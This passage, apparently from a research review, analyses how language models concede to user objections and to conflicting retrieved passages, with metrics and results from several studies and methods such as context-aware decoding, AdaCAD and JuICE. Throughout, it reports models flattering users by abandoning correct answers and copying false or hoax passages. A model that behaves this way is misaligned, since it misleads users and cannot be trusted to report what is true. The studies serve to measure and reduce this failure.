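This measure does not show whether disputes make answers more accurate, which also depends on how many first answers were right to begin with. If a is the share of first answers that are right, g the share of wrong answers the model corrects, and f the share of right answers it loses, then

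change in accuracy = (1 − a)g − af

Suppose that when a user disputes its answers, a model corrects 30% of the wrong ones (g = 0.3) and abandons 10% of the right ones (f = 0.1). If its initial accuracy, a, is 80%, disputing 100 answers corrects 6 and loses 8, so accuracy falls by 2 percentage points. If a is 60%, it corrects 12 and loses 6, so accuracy rises by 6 points. The rates are the same in both cases, but in the first the model has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct. Gains and losses are equal when a = g / (g + f), which is 75% here.

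In practice, *a* should be the model's accuracy on the answers that users dispute. If a model is right 80% of the time but users dispute wrong answers four times as often as right ones, half of the disputed answers are wrong. The same model then gains 10 points on the disputed answers. Experiments that dispute every answer therefore understate the value of conceding to users who object selectively.

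Many studies report only g and f. The difference g − f is a lower limit on truth-tracking. Every right answer the model abandons counts towards f, but an abandoned wrong answer counts towards g only if its replacement is right.

### How accurate retrieval hides copying

A hypothetical model always adopts the answer on the last page it reads. If a share r of those pages is right, whether or not the model's first answer was right, the model corrects r of its wrong answers and loses 1 − r of its right ones. Its accuracy changes by r − a, where a is its starting accuracy. The table shows the results for a model that starts at 80%.

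| Pages that are right | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | g − f | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 5% | +90 points | +15 points |
| 80% | 80% | 20% | +60 points | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | −30 points |
| 20% | 20% | 80% | −60 points | −60 points |

With good pages, this model seems to recognize its own mistakes almost perfectly, yet it treats every page the same way.

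A fairer test would include all four combinations of right and wrong answers from the model and right and wrong passages. ClashEval, in which Wu and colleagues altered the answers in some passages, covers the two combinations where either the model's answer or the passage is right, but not both.

| 2024 model | Claude Opus | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the passage when only the passage was right | 90.1% | 90.3% |
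| Followed the passage when only the model's answer was right | 31.3% | 60.8% |
| Gave up a wrong first answer | 95.8% | 95.9% |
| Gave up a right first answer | 41.5% | 67.3% |
| Truth-tracking | 54.3 points | 28.6 points |

The rates for giving up an answer include replies that matched neither the model's first answer nor the passage. The two models look the same when compared only on correct passages, but the results on wrong passages show that Opus was nearly twice as good at telling when to concede.

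How much this matters depends on how often the search returns a correct passage. If the passage were right in 95% of these conflicts, Opus would answer correctly 88.5% of the time and GPT-4o 87.4%. If it were right in half of them, the figures would be 74.3% and 61.5%, the accuracies Wu and colleagues report. A company that tested the two models on a well-kept document collection could easily conclude that they were equally good at handling conflicts.

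A model can give in less often without judging better. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to each prompt, the models followed wrong passages less often, but their overall accuracy fell because they more often gave an answer that matched neither side.

### Three senses of "most recent"

"Latest text" can mean text that comes last in the context, has the newest date, or was written after the model's training ended. A page fetched during a dispute is often all three, so ordinary conversations do not show which one a model responds to.

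Two examples distinguish conceding to the truth from conceding to the latest text. In the first, a user asks who runs PayPal, where Enrique Lores replaced Alex Chriss on March 1, 2026. A model trained before that date answers Chriss. Its search returns the announcement of the change, followed by a 2025 profile of Chriss. In the second, the model correctly says that a bridge opened in 1932. Its search returns an old archive page with that date, followed by a hoax published this morning that gives 1951.

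| Rule | PayPal's chief executive | The bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the last text in the context | Wrong | Wrong |
| Follow the newest date | Right | Wrong |
| Follow text written after training | Right | Wrong |

If the search had listed the pages in the opposite order, the first rule would have been right both times, although the evidence would have been the same.

Dates help with PayPal because its chief executive can change, so the old profile may have been accurate when it was published. They don't help in the same way with the bridge, whose opening date cannot change, although a newer page might report a discovery in the archives. The model could not have memorized a page published after its training. That is a good reason to check a fact that may have changed, but not to believe the page, since a hoax published today about PayPal's chief executive would pass both date rules.

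Models respond to publication dates even when the dates are made up, and a hoaxer can put any date on a text. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, added artificial publication dates to passages and had seven models rank them by relevance to a query. All seven favored passages with newer dates. The average publication year of the top ten moved forward by up to 4.78 years, and some passages moved by as many as 95 places. Larger models showed a smaller effect. The study tested GPT-4o and other models from its time or earlier, and it measured rankings, not answers.

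In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) varied the dates of two conflicting sources separately from their order in the prompt. They gave seven open models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, a series of simulated risk readings and a written summary that pointed to opposite forecasts. In one test, the two sources covered different periods. In another, they covered the same period, but either half the readings were missing or a note described the observations behind the summary as incomplete or corrupted. The models used the dates more consistently than these signs of unreliability. In most cases, they were also more accurate when the correct source came last.

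In the test of dates, the newer source was always the right one to follow, so a model could have scored perfectly by always following it. The study therefore shows that these models can use dates, but it doesn't show whether they can identify when a date matters.

### Reversing the order of passages

In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) used 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one web page that supported the right answer and one that contradicted it. They reversed the order of the two pages without changing the text of either. The table shows the average accuracy of six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

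| Documents in the prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.4% |
| Correct one only | 91.6% |
| Incorrect one only | 42.5% |
| Correct, then incorrect | 82.5% |
| Incorrect, then correct | 71.4% |

Reversing the order of the documents changed 11.4% to 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. All six models were more accurate when the correct document came first, by 19.3 points for Phi-4 but only 2.1 for Qwen3.5-9B, which was not statistically significant. When asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B answered yes in one order and no in the other, each with a probability near 100%. Its confidence therefore did not indicate that its answer depended on the order.

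These models favored the first document, whereas the models Carletti and colleagues tested generally favored the last. The placement of the question may explain the difference. Han and colleagues put it before the documents, and Carletti and colleagues put it after the evidence, so in both studies the models favored the source nearest the question. Nobody has tested this explanation on the two sets of materials. Naphade also found a slight advantage for early passages.

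The position of information can affect how well a model uses it, even when nothing contradicts it. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) moved the record containing the answer through eight positions in a long tool result. Models tended to do better when the record came later, and performance varied by 5% for GPT-4o and 75% for Mistral Large. A model that follows the last passage may therefore have overlooked the earlier one rather than judged it less credible.

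### Presenting the same argument as an objection

In a conversation, a claim's position also determines who is making it. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) compared how models responded to the same argument when a user raised it as an objection and when it was one of two answers to judge. They collected multiple-choice answers, with reasoning, from several models and paired each with a conflicting answer from another model. The first answer was right in about half the pairs, and the challenging answer was right in the rest.

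In the judging condition, the model received the question and both answers in one message and chose between them. In the conversation, the second answer came as a follow-up turn. Seven of the eight models adopted the challenging answer more often in the conversation, while GPT-4o mini adopted it more often when judging. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the seven, gave up 80.3% of its right answers after an objection but 43.4% when judging.

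The researchers also varied the wording of the objection. The table gives averages for the eight models, and small discrepancies come from rounding.

| How the model met the other answer | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, as a judge | 31.1% | 55.7% | 24.6 points |
| Objection with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 21.1 points |
| Objection with the answer only, formally worded | 16.4% | 31.7% | 15.2 points |
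| "Are you sure? I think the answer is" and an option | 42.5% | 64.5% | 22.0 points |
| "The answer should be" and an option | 75.7% | 92.9% | 17.1 points |

The wording of an objection strongly affected how often the models conceded, but had much less effect on how well they told right from wrong. The blunt "The answer should be" led them to correct the most wrong answers and to abandon by far the most right ones. An objection with full reasoning improved truth-tracking by only about 6 points over a formal objection without reasons, even though the reasoning always led to the right answer when the model had been wrong. Much of the models' ability to tell right from wrong must therefore have come from their own knowledge of the questions.

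Kim and Khashabi describe the difference as a net effect on accuracy, but it is proportional to the change in accuracy only when half the first answers are right. If a model is right 80% of the time and the user objects to every answer, then at the average rates, full reasoning would lower accuracy by about 23 points and judging side by side would lower it by about 14. The formal objection without reasons has the smallest difference in the table, but would lower accuracy by only about 7 points.

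Kim and Khashabi recommend that users who want to correct a model open a new session and ask it to compare the two answers. This should reduce deference, but comparing this approach with a follow-up doesn't show why, because the follow-up changes both the speaker and the turn. The follow-up also comes last, and in *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, coming last was enough to increase agreement with the user.

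### Objections without evidence

Any test of search needs a baseline showing how often models change their answers when they receive no evidence. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) provides one for four models from 2025. Each model answered 200 math and reasoning questions, and the researchers then replied either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" The rates below come from their counts.

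| Model | Reply | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | g − f | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | "Are you sure?" | 7 of 31 (22.6%) | 2 of 169 (1.2%) | +21.4 | +2.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | "You are wrong!" | 11 of 31 (35.5%) | 14 of 169 (8.3%) | +27.2 | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | "Are you sure?" | 10 of 69 (14.5%) | 9 of 131 (6.9%) | +7.6 | +0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | "You are wrong!" | 11 of 69 (15.9%) | 93 of 131 (71.0%) | −55.1 | −41.0 |
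| GPT-5.2 | "Are you sure?" | 6 of 67 (9.0%) | 72 of 133 (54.1%) | −45.2 | −33.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | "You are wrong!" | 11 of 67 (16.4%) | 30 of 133 (22.6%) | −6.1 | −9.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | "Are you sure?" | 12 of 127 (9.4%) | 6 of 73 (8.2%) | +1.2 | +3.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | "You are wrong!" | 18 of 127 (14.2%) | 14 of 73 (19.2%) | −5.0 | +2.0 |

After "You are wrong!", Gemini had the best difference between the rate at which it corrected wrong answers and the rate at which it abandoned right ones, but its accuracy fell. Llama's difference was negative, yet its accuracy rose. This happened because Gemini started with 169 right answers it could lose and Llama with only 73. Ranking the two by change in accuracy alone would therefore wrongly put Llama ahead of Gemini on judgment.

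The large negative figures do not prove that GPT-5.2 and Claude were more willing to give up right answers than wrong ones. GPT-5.2 may also have abandoned about half of its 67 wrong answers after "Are you sure?" but found the right replacement for only six. Either way, the question made its answers much less accurate. Claude was steady after the same question but gave up most of its right answers after "You are wrong!", so a test with only one kind of objection could have made either model look reliable.

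Saadat and Nemzer's summary score hides these differences. A question gets two points if the model's answers before and after the objection are both right, one if only one is right, and none if both are wrong, so a capitulation scores the same as a correction. Scaled to 100, the score is the average of the model's accuracy before and after the objection, so it mostly rewards being right initially.

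The confidence score has a similar weakness. It adds a model's stated confidence when the answer is right and subtracts it when the answer is wrong. Gemini scored 13,795 and would have scored 13,800 by claiming 100% confidence every time, so the score doesn't show that Gemini could tell which of its answers were wrong. Gemini gave only 31 wrong answers, so each one changes its correction rate by about 3 percentage points.

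### Time to reason before replying

*Room to Reconsider* shows that whether an objection helps can depend on the length of the reply. The user challenged every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and the models could write up to 96, 256 or 1,024 tokens before giving a final answer. The questions came from MMLU, which covers academic subjects, and ARC-Challenge, which covers school science. Each pair in the table gives the figure for short replies (96 tokens, or 256 for OLMo 2) first, then the figure for 1,024 tokens.

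| Model and questions | First answers right | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 66% | 12.3% → 43.2% | 8.4% → 13.6% | −1.3 → +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 70% | 21.8% → 43.1% | 13.0% → 12.6% | −2.6 → +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 86% | 21.3% → 49.6% | 3.6% → 3.6% | −0.1 → +3.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B, MMLU | 59% | 27.3% → 33.7% | 16.9% → 19.7% | +1.2 → +2.2 |

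Longer replies increased corrections much more than capitulations. The three Qwen gains with long replies were statistically significant, but OLMo's were not. A benchmark that requires short replies may therefore make a model look sycophantic by cutting off the reasoning it would have used to find its mistakes.

The paper uses these rates to calculate a break-even threshold, g / (g + f), and an objection helps if first-answer accuracy is below it. For OLMo on ARC, the threshold was 74.2% and accuracy was 76.6%, which fits the estimated loss of 1.2 points, though that loss could be due to chance. Qwen3-4B was right more often than OLMo on the same questions but still gained accuracy, because its threshold was 93.2%. The threshold comes from rearranging the accuracy equation, so it describes a model whose rates are already known. It can't predict the rates for a new model or a different kind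 of objection.

The objection may not have caused the gains. The models gave their first answers as a single letter with no written reasoning, so a long second reply was their first chance to work through the problem. The study has no condition in which the models reasoned at length without an objection. If they had reasoned before the first answer, they might have had fewer mistakes to correct in the second.

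Counting apologies would also have greatly overstated OLMo's capitulation rate. The model opened about 80% of its long replies on MMLU by conceding, in phrases like "You're right", but abandoned only 19.7% of its right answers.

The researchers also tried to reduce capitulation by adding a fixed pattern to Qwen3-4B's activations while it answered without reasoning. At full strength, this lowered the share of right answers lost from 6.1% to zero, but corrections fell from 13.8% to 1.5% and accuracy stayed the same. Applying the pattern only when a classifier predicted that the first answer was right raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when it was applied only to answers that were actually right. The difficulty was in recognizing which first answers were wrong, since the pattern already made the model firmer.

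All four models in the study were small (up to 8 billion parameters), and the user never gave a reason or a source. Even with full replies, Qwen3-4B still abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had given a probability of at least 90%.

### The Chameleon benchmark

*The Chameleon Nature of LLMs* (Ratnakar and Raghavendra, 2025) tests models that search again at every turn. Its benchmark has 1,180 conversations of 15 questions each, on contested subjects such as gene editing and nutrition. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and 30% to 40% of them ask for counter-evidence, criticize methods, pose hypothetical cases or ask about trade-offs. For each question, the tested model wrote a search query, received the top 20 Google results and answered. GPT-4o then labeled the answer supportive, critical, balanced or unclear.

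| Model | Average changes of stance per conversation | Source re-use |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 0.07 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.4 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.2 | 0.80 |

Source re-use is the average share of a reply's sources that had appeared earlier in the conversation. It correlated with the number of stance changes (0.429) and with confidence (0.627). Ratnakar and Raghavendra conclude that models with few sources compensate by treating claims in the user's question as authoritative.

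The correlations do not support this causal claim. A correlation of 0.429 means source re-use accounts for about 18% of the variation in stance changes. The three models differ in many other ways, any of which could make one model both repeat sources and change its stance. To test the claim, researchers would need to keep the model and questions fixed and vary only the number of distinct sources.

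The benchmark's main measure makes the link look stronger than it is, because it includes source re-use in its formula:

Chameleon score = √((S² + K² + R²) / 3)

S is the share of turns on which the model changes its stance, K is its average confidence when it does, and R is the rate at which it reuses sources. Raising R from 0.1 to 0.8 while S stays at 0.4 and K at 0.7 raises the score from 0.47 to 0.66. If K counts as zero when there are no changes, a model that never changed its stance but always cited the same pages would score 0.58, which the paper classes as "severe reliability issues". A graph of this score against source reuse therefore tends to slope upward however the models behave.

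The stance labels can also show a change of opinion that didn't happen. GPT-4o is instructed to label a reply supportive if it agrees with the question's premise and critical if it disputes it. If one question assumes that a vaccine works and the next assumes that it doesn't, a model with a steady opinion would get one supportive label and one critical label. A model that lists evidence against a claim at the user's request may also seem to have changed sides. The confidence figure is based on how certain GPT-4o sounds when it explains its label, so it may reflect GPT-4o more than the model being tested.

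Even with better labels, the benchmark could not measure whether concessions follow the truth, because its topics have no agreed right answer to check the first reply against. It does show that replies from search-enabled models can vary a great deal over a long conversation. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, made almost no difference, so random sampling probably doesn't explain the variation.

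### Judging the outcome or the evidence

A concession can be assessed by whether the resulting answer is correct (truth-tracking) or by whether the evidence justified the change (Bayes' rule). *BASIL* argues against relying on outcomes alone because a prompt meant to provoke sycophancy may contain valid evidence, which can make changing the answer rational. Checking accuracy also requires a known right answer and detects only changes that end in error.

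It is fairer to judge a single reply by the evidence the model had, since a model can follow good evidence to a wrong answer. Outcomes matter more when judging how a model handles disputes in general, because luck should average out over many cases, but those cases must include pages that are incorrect. The hypothetical copying model gained 15 points when 95% of pages were right, and relying on such accurate pages would be sensible. Its fault was that it would have copied just as readily from pages that were right 20% of the time.

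A good test of the evidence standard would therefore vary the quality of the evidence and check whether concessions change with it. Zhang and colleagues did this for conflicts between two sources by swapping track records.

It is harder to say which evidence a model should be responsible for. GPT-5.6 Luna wrongly confirmed Chriss as PayPal's chief executive without opening any of its search results. Judging Luna only by the text it had read would excuse a mistake it could have avoided by opening a page. A fair standard should include evidence the model could easily have obtained, particularly after a user has given it a reason to check.

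The objection in *Room to Reconsider* added no information, so a strict reading of Bayes' rule would have Qwen3-4B keep all its answers. Those include the 43.2% of its wrong MMLU answers that it corrected by reasoning for longer. The model could correct them without new evidence because its first answers had not made full use of what it could already work out.

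## Methods for balancing memory and retrieved evidence

A model that searches again still has to choose between its memory and the page it finds. Researchers have proposed many methods for improving that choice, based on different assumptions. Some assume that the model should follow the context. Others favor whichever source the model is more confident in, and still others keep both answers and show the grounds for each. One method also searches for evidence against the model's first answer. All of these are broader than fine-tuning against repetition, which targets a single error, and instructions against sycophancy, which also made models less likely to adopt answers from better sources.

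### Amplifying the passage

Models from 2023 and earlier often ignored a passage that contradicted their memory. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, give the example of LLaMA, which had a document in its context listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022 but still answered that the country had won two. Their remedy, context-aware decoding, runs the model with and without the passage for every token and favors the tokens that the passage made more likely:

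adjusted P(y) ∝ P(y with context) × [P(y with context) / P(y without context)]^α

The sign ∝ means that a final step rescales the results to add up to 1. The power α sets the strength of the adjustment, and there is no adjustment when α is 0.

Suppose a model's memory gives answer A a probability of 0.8 and answer B 0.2, and a passage supporting B changes both to 0.5. The table shows the calculation for a power of 1.

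| Answer | Without the passage | With the passage | Adjusted score | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 × (0.5 / 0.8) = 0.3125 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 × (0.5 / 0.2) = 1.25 | 0.8 |

B ends up with 0.8 whether or not it is true, because nothing in the formula depends on the quality of the passage.

By Bayes' rule, the model gave the passage a likelihood ratio of 4, since the passage changed the odds of B against A from 1:4 to 1:1. A power of 1 applies that ratio twice, as if a second, independent page had also supported B. This can help a model that gives passages too little weight, but it harms one that gives them too much, as the models in ClashEval did.

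Shi and colleagues tested the method on Longpre and colleagues' swapped-name passages. With a power of 1, the share of questions on which LLaMA 30B gave the swapped-in answer rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. The test counted these false answers as correct because it measured whether the model followed the text. The model's accuracy on the original passages also rose, from 23.8% to 34.0%. The method did less for FLAN-T5 11B, which had already been trained on the original questions. With the method, it followed altered passages slightly more often (77.1%, up from 73.0%) and original ones slightly less often (82.5%, down from 85.5%).

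#### Adapting the power to the conflict

A fixed power can also cause errors when the passage agrees with the model's memory. Suppose the passage raises the probability of the right answer from 0.80 to 0.90 and that of an irrelevant name from 0.0001 to 0.05. With a power of 1, the right answer scores about 1 and the irrelevant name scores 0.05 × (0.05 / 0.0001) = 25, so the model gives the name. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, report a similar failure. When they asked how many steps the CN Tower has, context-aware decoding produced a sentence about a police officer who had climbed them in under eight minutes.

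AdaCAD sets the power for each token to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities with and without the passage, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. In the example with A and B, the divergence is about 0.07, so B rises only from 0.50 to about 0.53. If the passage had raised B to 0.95, the power would be about 0.48.

Wang and colleagues compared the methods using passages that contradicted Llama 3 70B's memory and passages they had edited to agree with it. The table shows how often the model gave the answer in the passage.

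| Decoding method | Passage contradicts memory | Passage agrees with memory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.6% | 88.2% | 69.9% |
| Context-aware, power of 1 | 79.6% | 64.0% | 71.8% |
| AdaCAD | 62.8% | 86.4% | 74.6% |

AdaCAD scored an average of 14.2 percentage points higher than the version with a fixed power across four models and six question sets, but only 2.4 points higher than ordinary decoding. Much of its lead over the fixed version came from the choice of that power. When Wang and colleagues tuned the power separately for each of five question sets with Llama 3 8B, the best value was 0.25 or 0.5, and AdaCAD's lead over the fixed version fell to 3.4 points.

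#### Detecting a conflict without resolving it

The divergence measures how much the passage changed the model's probabilities, not whether it improved them. Swapping the probabilities with and without the passage would give the same value. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, tested the effect of this by giving Llama 3.1 8B the same questions with correct and false sets of facts. With false facts, AdaCAD's power at the first word of the answer averaged 0.375 when the model's closed-book answer was right and 0.367 when it was not.

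In 267 cases, the model was right from memory and the supplied facts were false. With a plain prompt, it answered incorrectly in 19.9% of them. Context-aware decoding raised this error rate to 47.9%, and AdaCAD raised it to 69.7%. The model answered correctly in only 11% to 13% of the cases under all three methods, so the two decoding methods mainly turned abstentions into errors. When the supplied facts were correct, AdaCAD had the best score of any method in the study.

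These methods also need the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

### Steering attention heads

Some researchers have tried to change how much a model relies on memory or context by adjusting its attention heads. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) divided the influential heads of GPT-2 XL into memory heads, which promote the memorized answer, and context heads, which promote the answer in the prompt. If each head had only one role, disabling the memory heads would make a model follow the context, and disabling the context heads would make it rely on memory.

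One of its experiments already suggested that the two sources are hard to separate. When the prompt contained both a sentence that supported the memorized answer and one that contradicted it, GPT-2 XL gave the memorized answer 97.6% of the time. But the model copied that answer from the supporting sentence instead of recalling it.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that a single attention head can carry both memorized knowledge and information from the context. They used single false sentences about world capitals to identify the four strongest memory heads in Gemma 2B, then tested those heads again with coherent false paragraphs. Disabling two of the heads now lowered the probability of the false answer by 0.13 and 0.17 and raised that of the memorized answer by 0.07 and 0.09, the opposite of the effect with single sentences.

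Disabling more heads did not always help either. With coherent false paragraphs and no heads disabled, the right answer had a probability of 0.03. Disabling the most useful head raised this to 0.12, and disabling the top three raised it to 0.24, but disabling the top ten gave only 0.14. Disabling a head changes what later heads receive, so a head that was copying from the context may start to retrieve a memorized fact. Disabling that head too would remove the signal the researchers wanted to strengthen.

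Just Run Twice (JuICE) first uses four examples to find attention heads that have the desired effect in every kind of conflict tested. For each question, the model runs once unchanged, and the method saves the outputs of those heads. During a second run, it adds scaled copies of the saved outputs to strengthen some heads and weaken others. Because the saved outputs come from an unaltered run, changes to early heads cannot distort the adjustments to later ones.

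The table shows Gemma 2B's average accuracy on six kinds of fact, such as the authors of books and the founders of companies.

| Context | Unchanged model | Told to use its memory | JuICE, steered towards memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.1% | 78.1% | 79.1% |
| One false sentence | 11.3% | 29.6% | 75.3% |
| Coherent false paragraph | 0.2% | 10.5% | 73.4% |

The model evidently still had most of the facts, even when the paragraph almost completely determined its answers. JuICE could also make models rely more on the context. On five sets of tasks that reward this, it raised three models' average scores from 35–45% to about 66%.

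However, someone must choose in advance whether JuICE should favor memory or context. The tests of memory always used false context, while the tests of context always counted the text as correct, even when names had been swapped. A search system can retrieve both accurate and inaccurate pages, and JuICE does not help tell them apart. The tests also used small base models (up to 8 billion parameters) that had not been trained for conversation.

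### Following the more confident side

A method could instead choose a side for each question according to how confident the model is. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, call the aim situated faithfulness. A model achieves it by answering correctly whether the passage is right or wrong, which requires it to trust the passage when its own knowledge is weak and to resist it when its knowledge is strong. Their measure gives equal weight to right and wrong passages:

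situated faithfulness = (accuracy with right passages + accuracy with wrong passages) / 2

The evaluation tested every question with both a correct passage and a wrong one. The questions came from six datasets, including ClashEval and PopQA. For one new dataset, RedditQA, the wrong passages were Reddit posts containing real factual mistakes. A model can get every question right when given the correct passage, but when given the wrong one it can only be right if it already knows the answer. The highest possible score is therefore halfway between the model's closed-book accuracy (its accuracy without any passage) and 100%.

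The table compares some of the methods.

| Method | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory alone | 59.0% | 47.4% |
| Ordinary prompt with the passage | 51.7% | 51.0% |
| Keep the memorized answer if its confidence is high enough | 66.9% | 58.7% |
| Answer from each source, then reason about which to trust | 69.5% | 53.5% |
| The same, after training on such reasoning | Not tested | 62.4% |
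| Highest possible score | 79.5% | 73.7% |

When half the retrieved passages were wrong, GPT-4o mini was less accurate with an ordinary retrieval prompt than with no passages. On RedditQA, it answered 80.7% of questions correctly from memory, 96.0% with correct passages, and 12.5% with incorrect ones.

Llama 3 8B did better with a fixed confidence rule than with its own reasoning about whether to trust its memory or the retrieved evidence. For example, when asked which city Richard Daley led as mayor for 21 years, Llama correctly stated his dates as mayor of Chicago, but then chose Philadelphia because the false passage contained so much detail about that city.

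Huang and colleagues trained Llama to avoid such mistakes. For each training question, they had it write one argument for the right side and one for the wrong side, then trained it to prefer the first. Its overall score rose by 8.9 points, and in the Daley example it now answered Chicago. Part of this gain may come from learning to expect planted errors. But its accuracy with correct passages also rose slightly, averaged over the six datasets, so the training did not simply teach it to reject passages.

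#### When the confidence is wrong

These methods depend on how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. In the earlier example with two possible dates, a model that is 90% confident in 1932 should still assign it a 69% probability after a source that is right 80% of the time gives 1934. But if the model's answers at that confidence are right only 60% of the time, the chance that the model is right and the source wrong is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the chance of the reverse is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The model would still assign 1932 a 69% probability, although it would be right in only about 27% of such conflicts.

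Confidence scores from two prompts are also hard to compare. Huang and colleagues found that the probabilities of a model's closed-book answers varied widely, while those of answers it had just read in a passage were mostly high. A rule that compares the raw numbers therefore tends to favor the passage. Comparing ranks instead, much as Wu and colleagues did in ClashEval, can correct for this. The table shows how using ranks affected the situated faithfulness of Llama 3 8B.

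| Questions | Closed-book accuracy | Comparing raw probabilities | Comparing ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedditQA | 76.7% | 58.5% | 76.4% |
| ClashEval | 19.3% | 47.1% | 39.4% |
| All six datasets | 47.4% | 53.5% | 56.0% |

Using ranks helped greatly on RedditQA, where the model could answer most questions from memory, but hurt on ClashEval, where it could answer few. This is probably because ranks discard the overall level of confidence. Even on a subject missing from the model's memory, its most confident guess still ranks first among its guesses, so the rule may select it over a good passage. Correcting confidence this way therefore requires some knowledge of the model's accuracy on the kind of question being asked.

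### Adding a prior for the context

Huang and colleagues made half their passages wrong, and a different share would have changed the results. Pham and Tran make this dependence explicit. They score a right answer as +1, a wrong one as −1 and an abstention as 0, and write π for the share of contexts that give the right answer. Any fixed rule then has the score

score = π × (score on right contexts) + (1 − π) × (score on wrong contexts)

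A method that scores +70 on right contexts and −70 on wrong ones scores +56 if 90% of the contexts are right, 0 if half are, and −56 if 10% are. Another fixed method may do better at one end of this range and worse at the other. Someone who knew the percentage of right contexts could switch methods accordingly and always do at least as well as any single method. This explains why papers that use different mixtures of right and wrong contexts recommend different methods.

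Pham and Tran's own system keeps the two sources separate for longer:

1. The model writes notes on what it knows about the facts in the context, each of which may confirm, contradict or add to a fact. It does this six times, and a note counts as better supported if it appears in more runs.
2. A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true and useful, and attaches a confidence to it.
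3. The model reads the question, the unedited context and the notes. It then states what the context supports, what it knows itself, and whether the two conflict.
4. A separate program, the selector, estimates the probability of each candidate answer and adjusts it for π. It gives the most likely answer if the probability exceeds 50%, and otherwise abstains.

The system is designed to set a note's confidence above its probability of being true when the note is useful, and below it when the note is peripheral. A note with a 50% chance of being true reaches the model with a confidence of 67% if it is useful or 20% if it is peripheral. A system that showed these numbers to users would need to explain the adjustment or convert them back to probabilities.

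The adjustment in the last step uses Bayes' rule again. Pham and Tran trained the selector on data in which 25% of the contexts were right, or odds of 1:3. Suppose it estimates a 40% chance that an answer from the context is right, so it would abstain. If a user expects 75% of contexts to be right, the prior odds are 3:1, nine times as high. This raises the odds that the answer is right from 2:3 to 6:1, or about 86%, so the system gives the answer.

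#### Tests with right and wrong contexts

To test the system, Pham and Tran built GRACE, a set of questions with facts from Wikidata. Each question appears with four different contexts, which give the correct facts, leave out the needed fact, replace it with a false one, or include both the true and the false fact. Because the question stays the same, any difference in a method's results must come from the context.

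Scores here are the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With Qwen3.5 35B, the new system scored 45.3 overall, compared with 29.4 for the best other method. With Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 35.0 and 27.5. Most of the gain came from contexts with missing or false facts. When the needed fact was false, Qwen scored −63.9 with a plain prompt and 17.9 with the new system. The advantage disappeared as the share of correct contexts approached 100%, because simply following the context is then hard to improve on.

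The system did less well on other questions. Pham and Tran registered their hypotheses in advance and ran it on 10,942 ClashEval records, 89% of which had an altered document. With the system, Llama scored −29.1, 11.1 points better than with a plain prompt but well below the −9.5 of a method that ignored the document and abstained on 62% of the questions. The selector was badly overconfident on these records, giving an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time.

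On 1,000 yes-or-no questions about housing law, Qwen scored only 2.0 with the new system, compared with 11.4 with a plain prompt. Qwen's own answers were wrong 60% of the time, so it had little reliable knowledge to weigh against the documents.

The system also needs a value for the prior, π. A company could estimate it by checking a sample of conflicts in its own document collection. Someone who asks about a bridge and gets four unfamiliar web pages has no such estimate, and a single value would treat a county archive and a travel blog alike. The selector also learned from graph facts, which are much tidier than web pages. Still, a stated prior is an improvement over context-aware decoding, where users can't see or change the built-in preference for the context.

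### Writing out both answers

Pham and Tran's system requires two trained components. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, use only a prompt, which also works with commercial models that do not reveal their probabilities. Their method, Context-Driven Decomposition, has the model write out five steps. If a retrieved page claims that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, the steps might go as follows:

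1. State the answer that the context supports: yes, it does.
2. State the answer from memory: no, it does not.
3. Compare the two answers.
4. If they conflict, identify the claim responsible and check it against established knowledge, in this case what medicine knows about the causes of arthritis.
5. Resolve the conflict and give a final answer.

Chen and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2,250 questions. Each question came with an original passage and a version that a model had altered by swapping names, shifting dates, introducing a contradiction or adding distracting evidence.

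| Method | Accuracy with altered passages | Accuracy with original passages |
|---|---|---|
| Standard retrieval | 63.0% | 84.9% |
| Instruction to override the context if it conflicts with established facts | 73.5% | Not reported |
| Context-Driven Decomposition | 78.1% | 67.2% |

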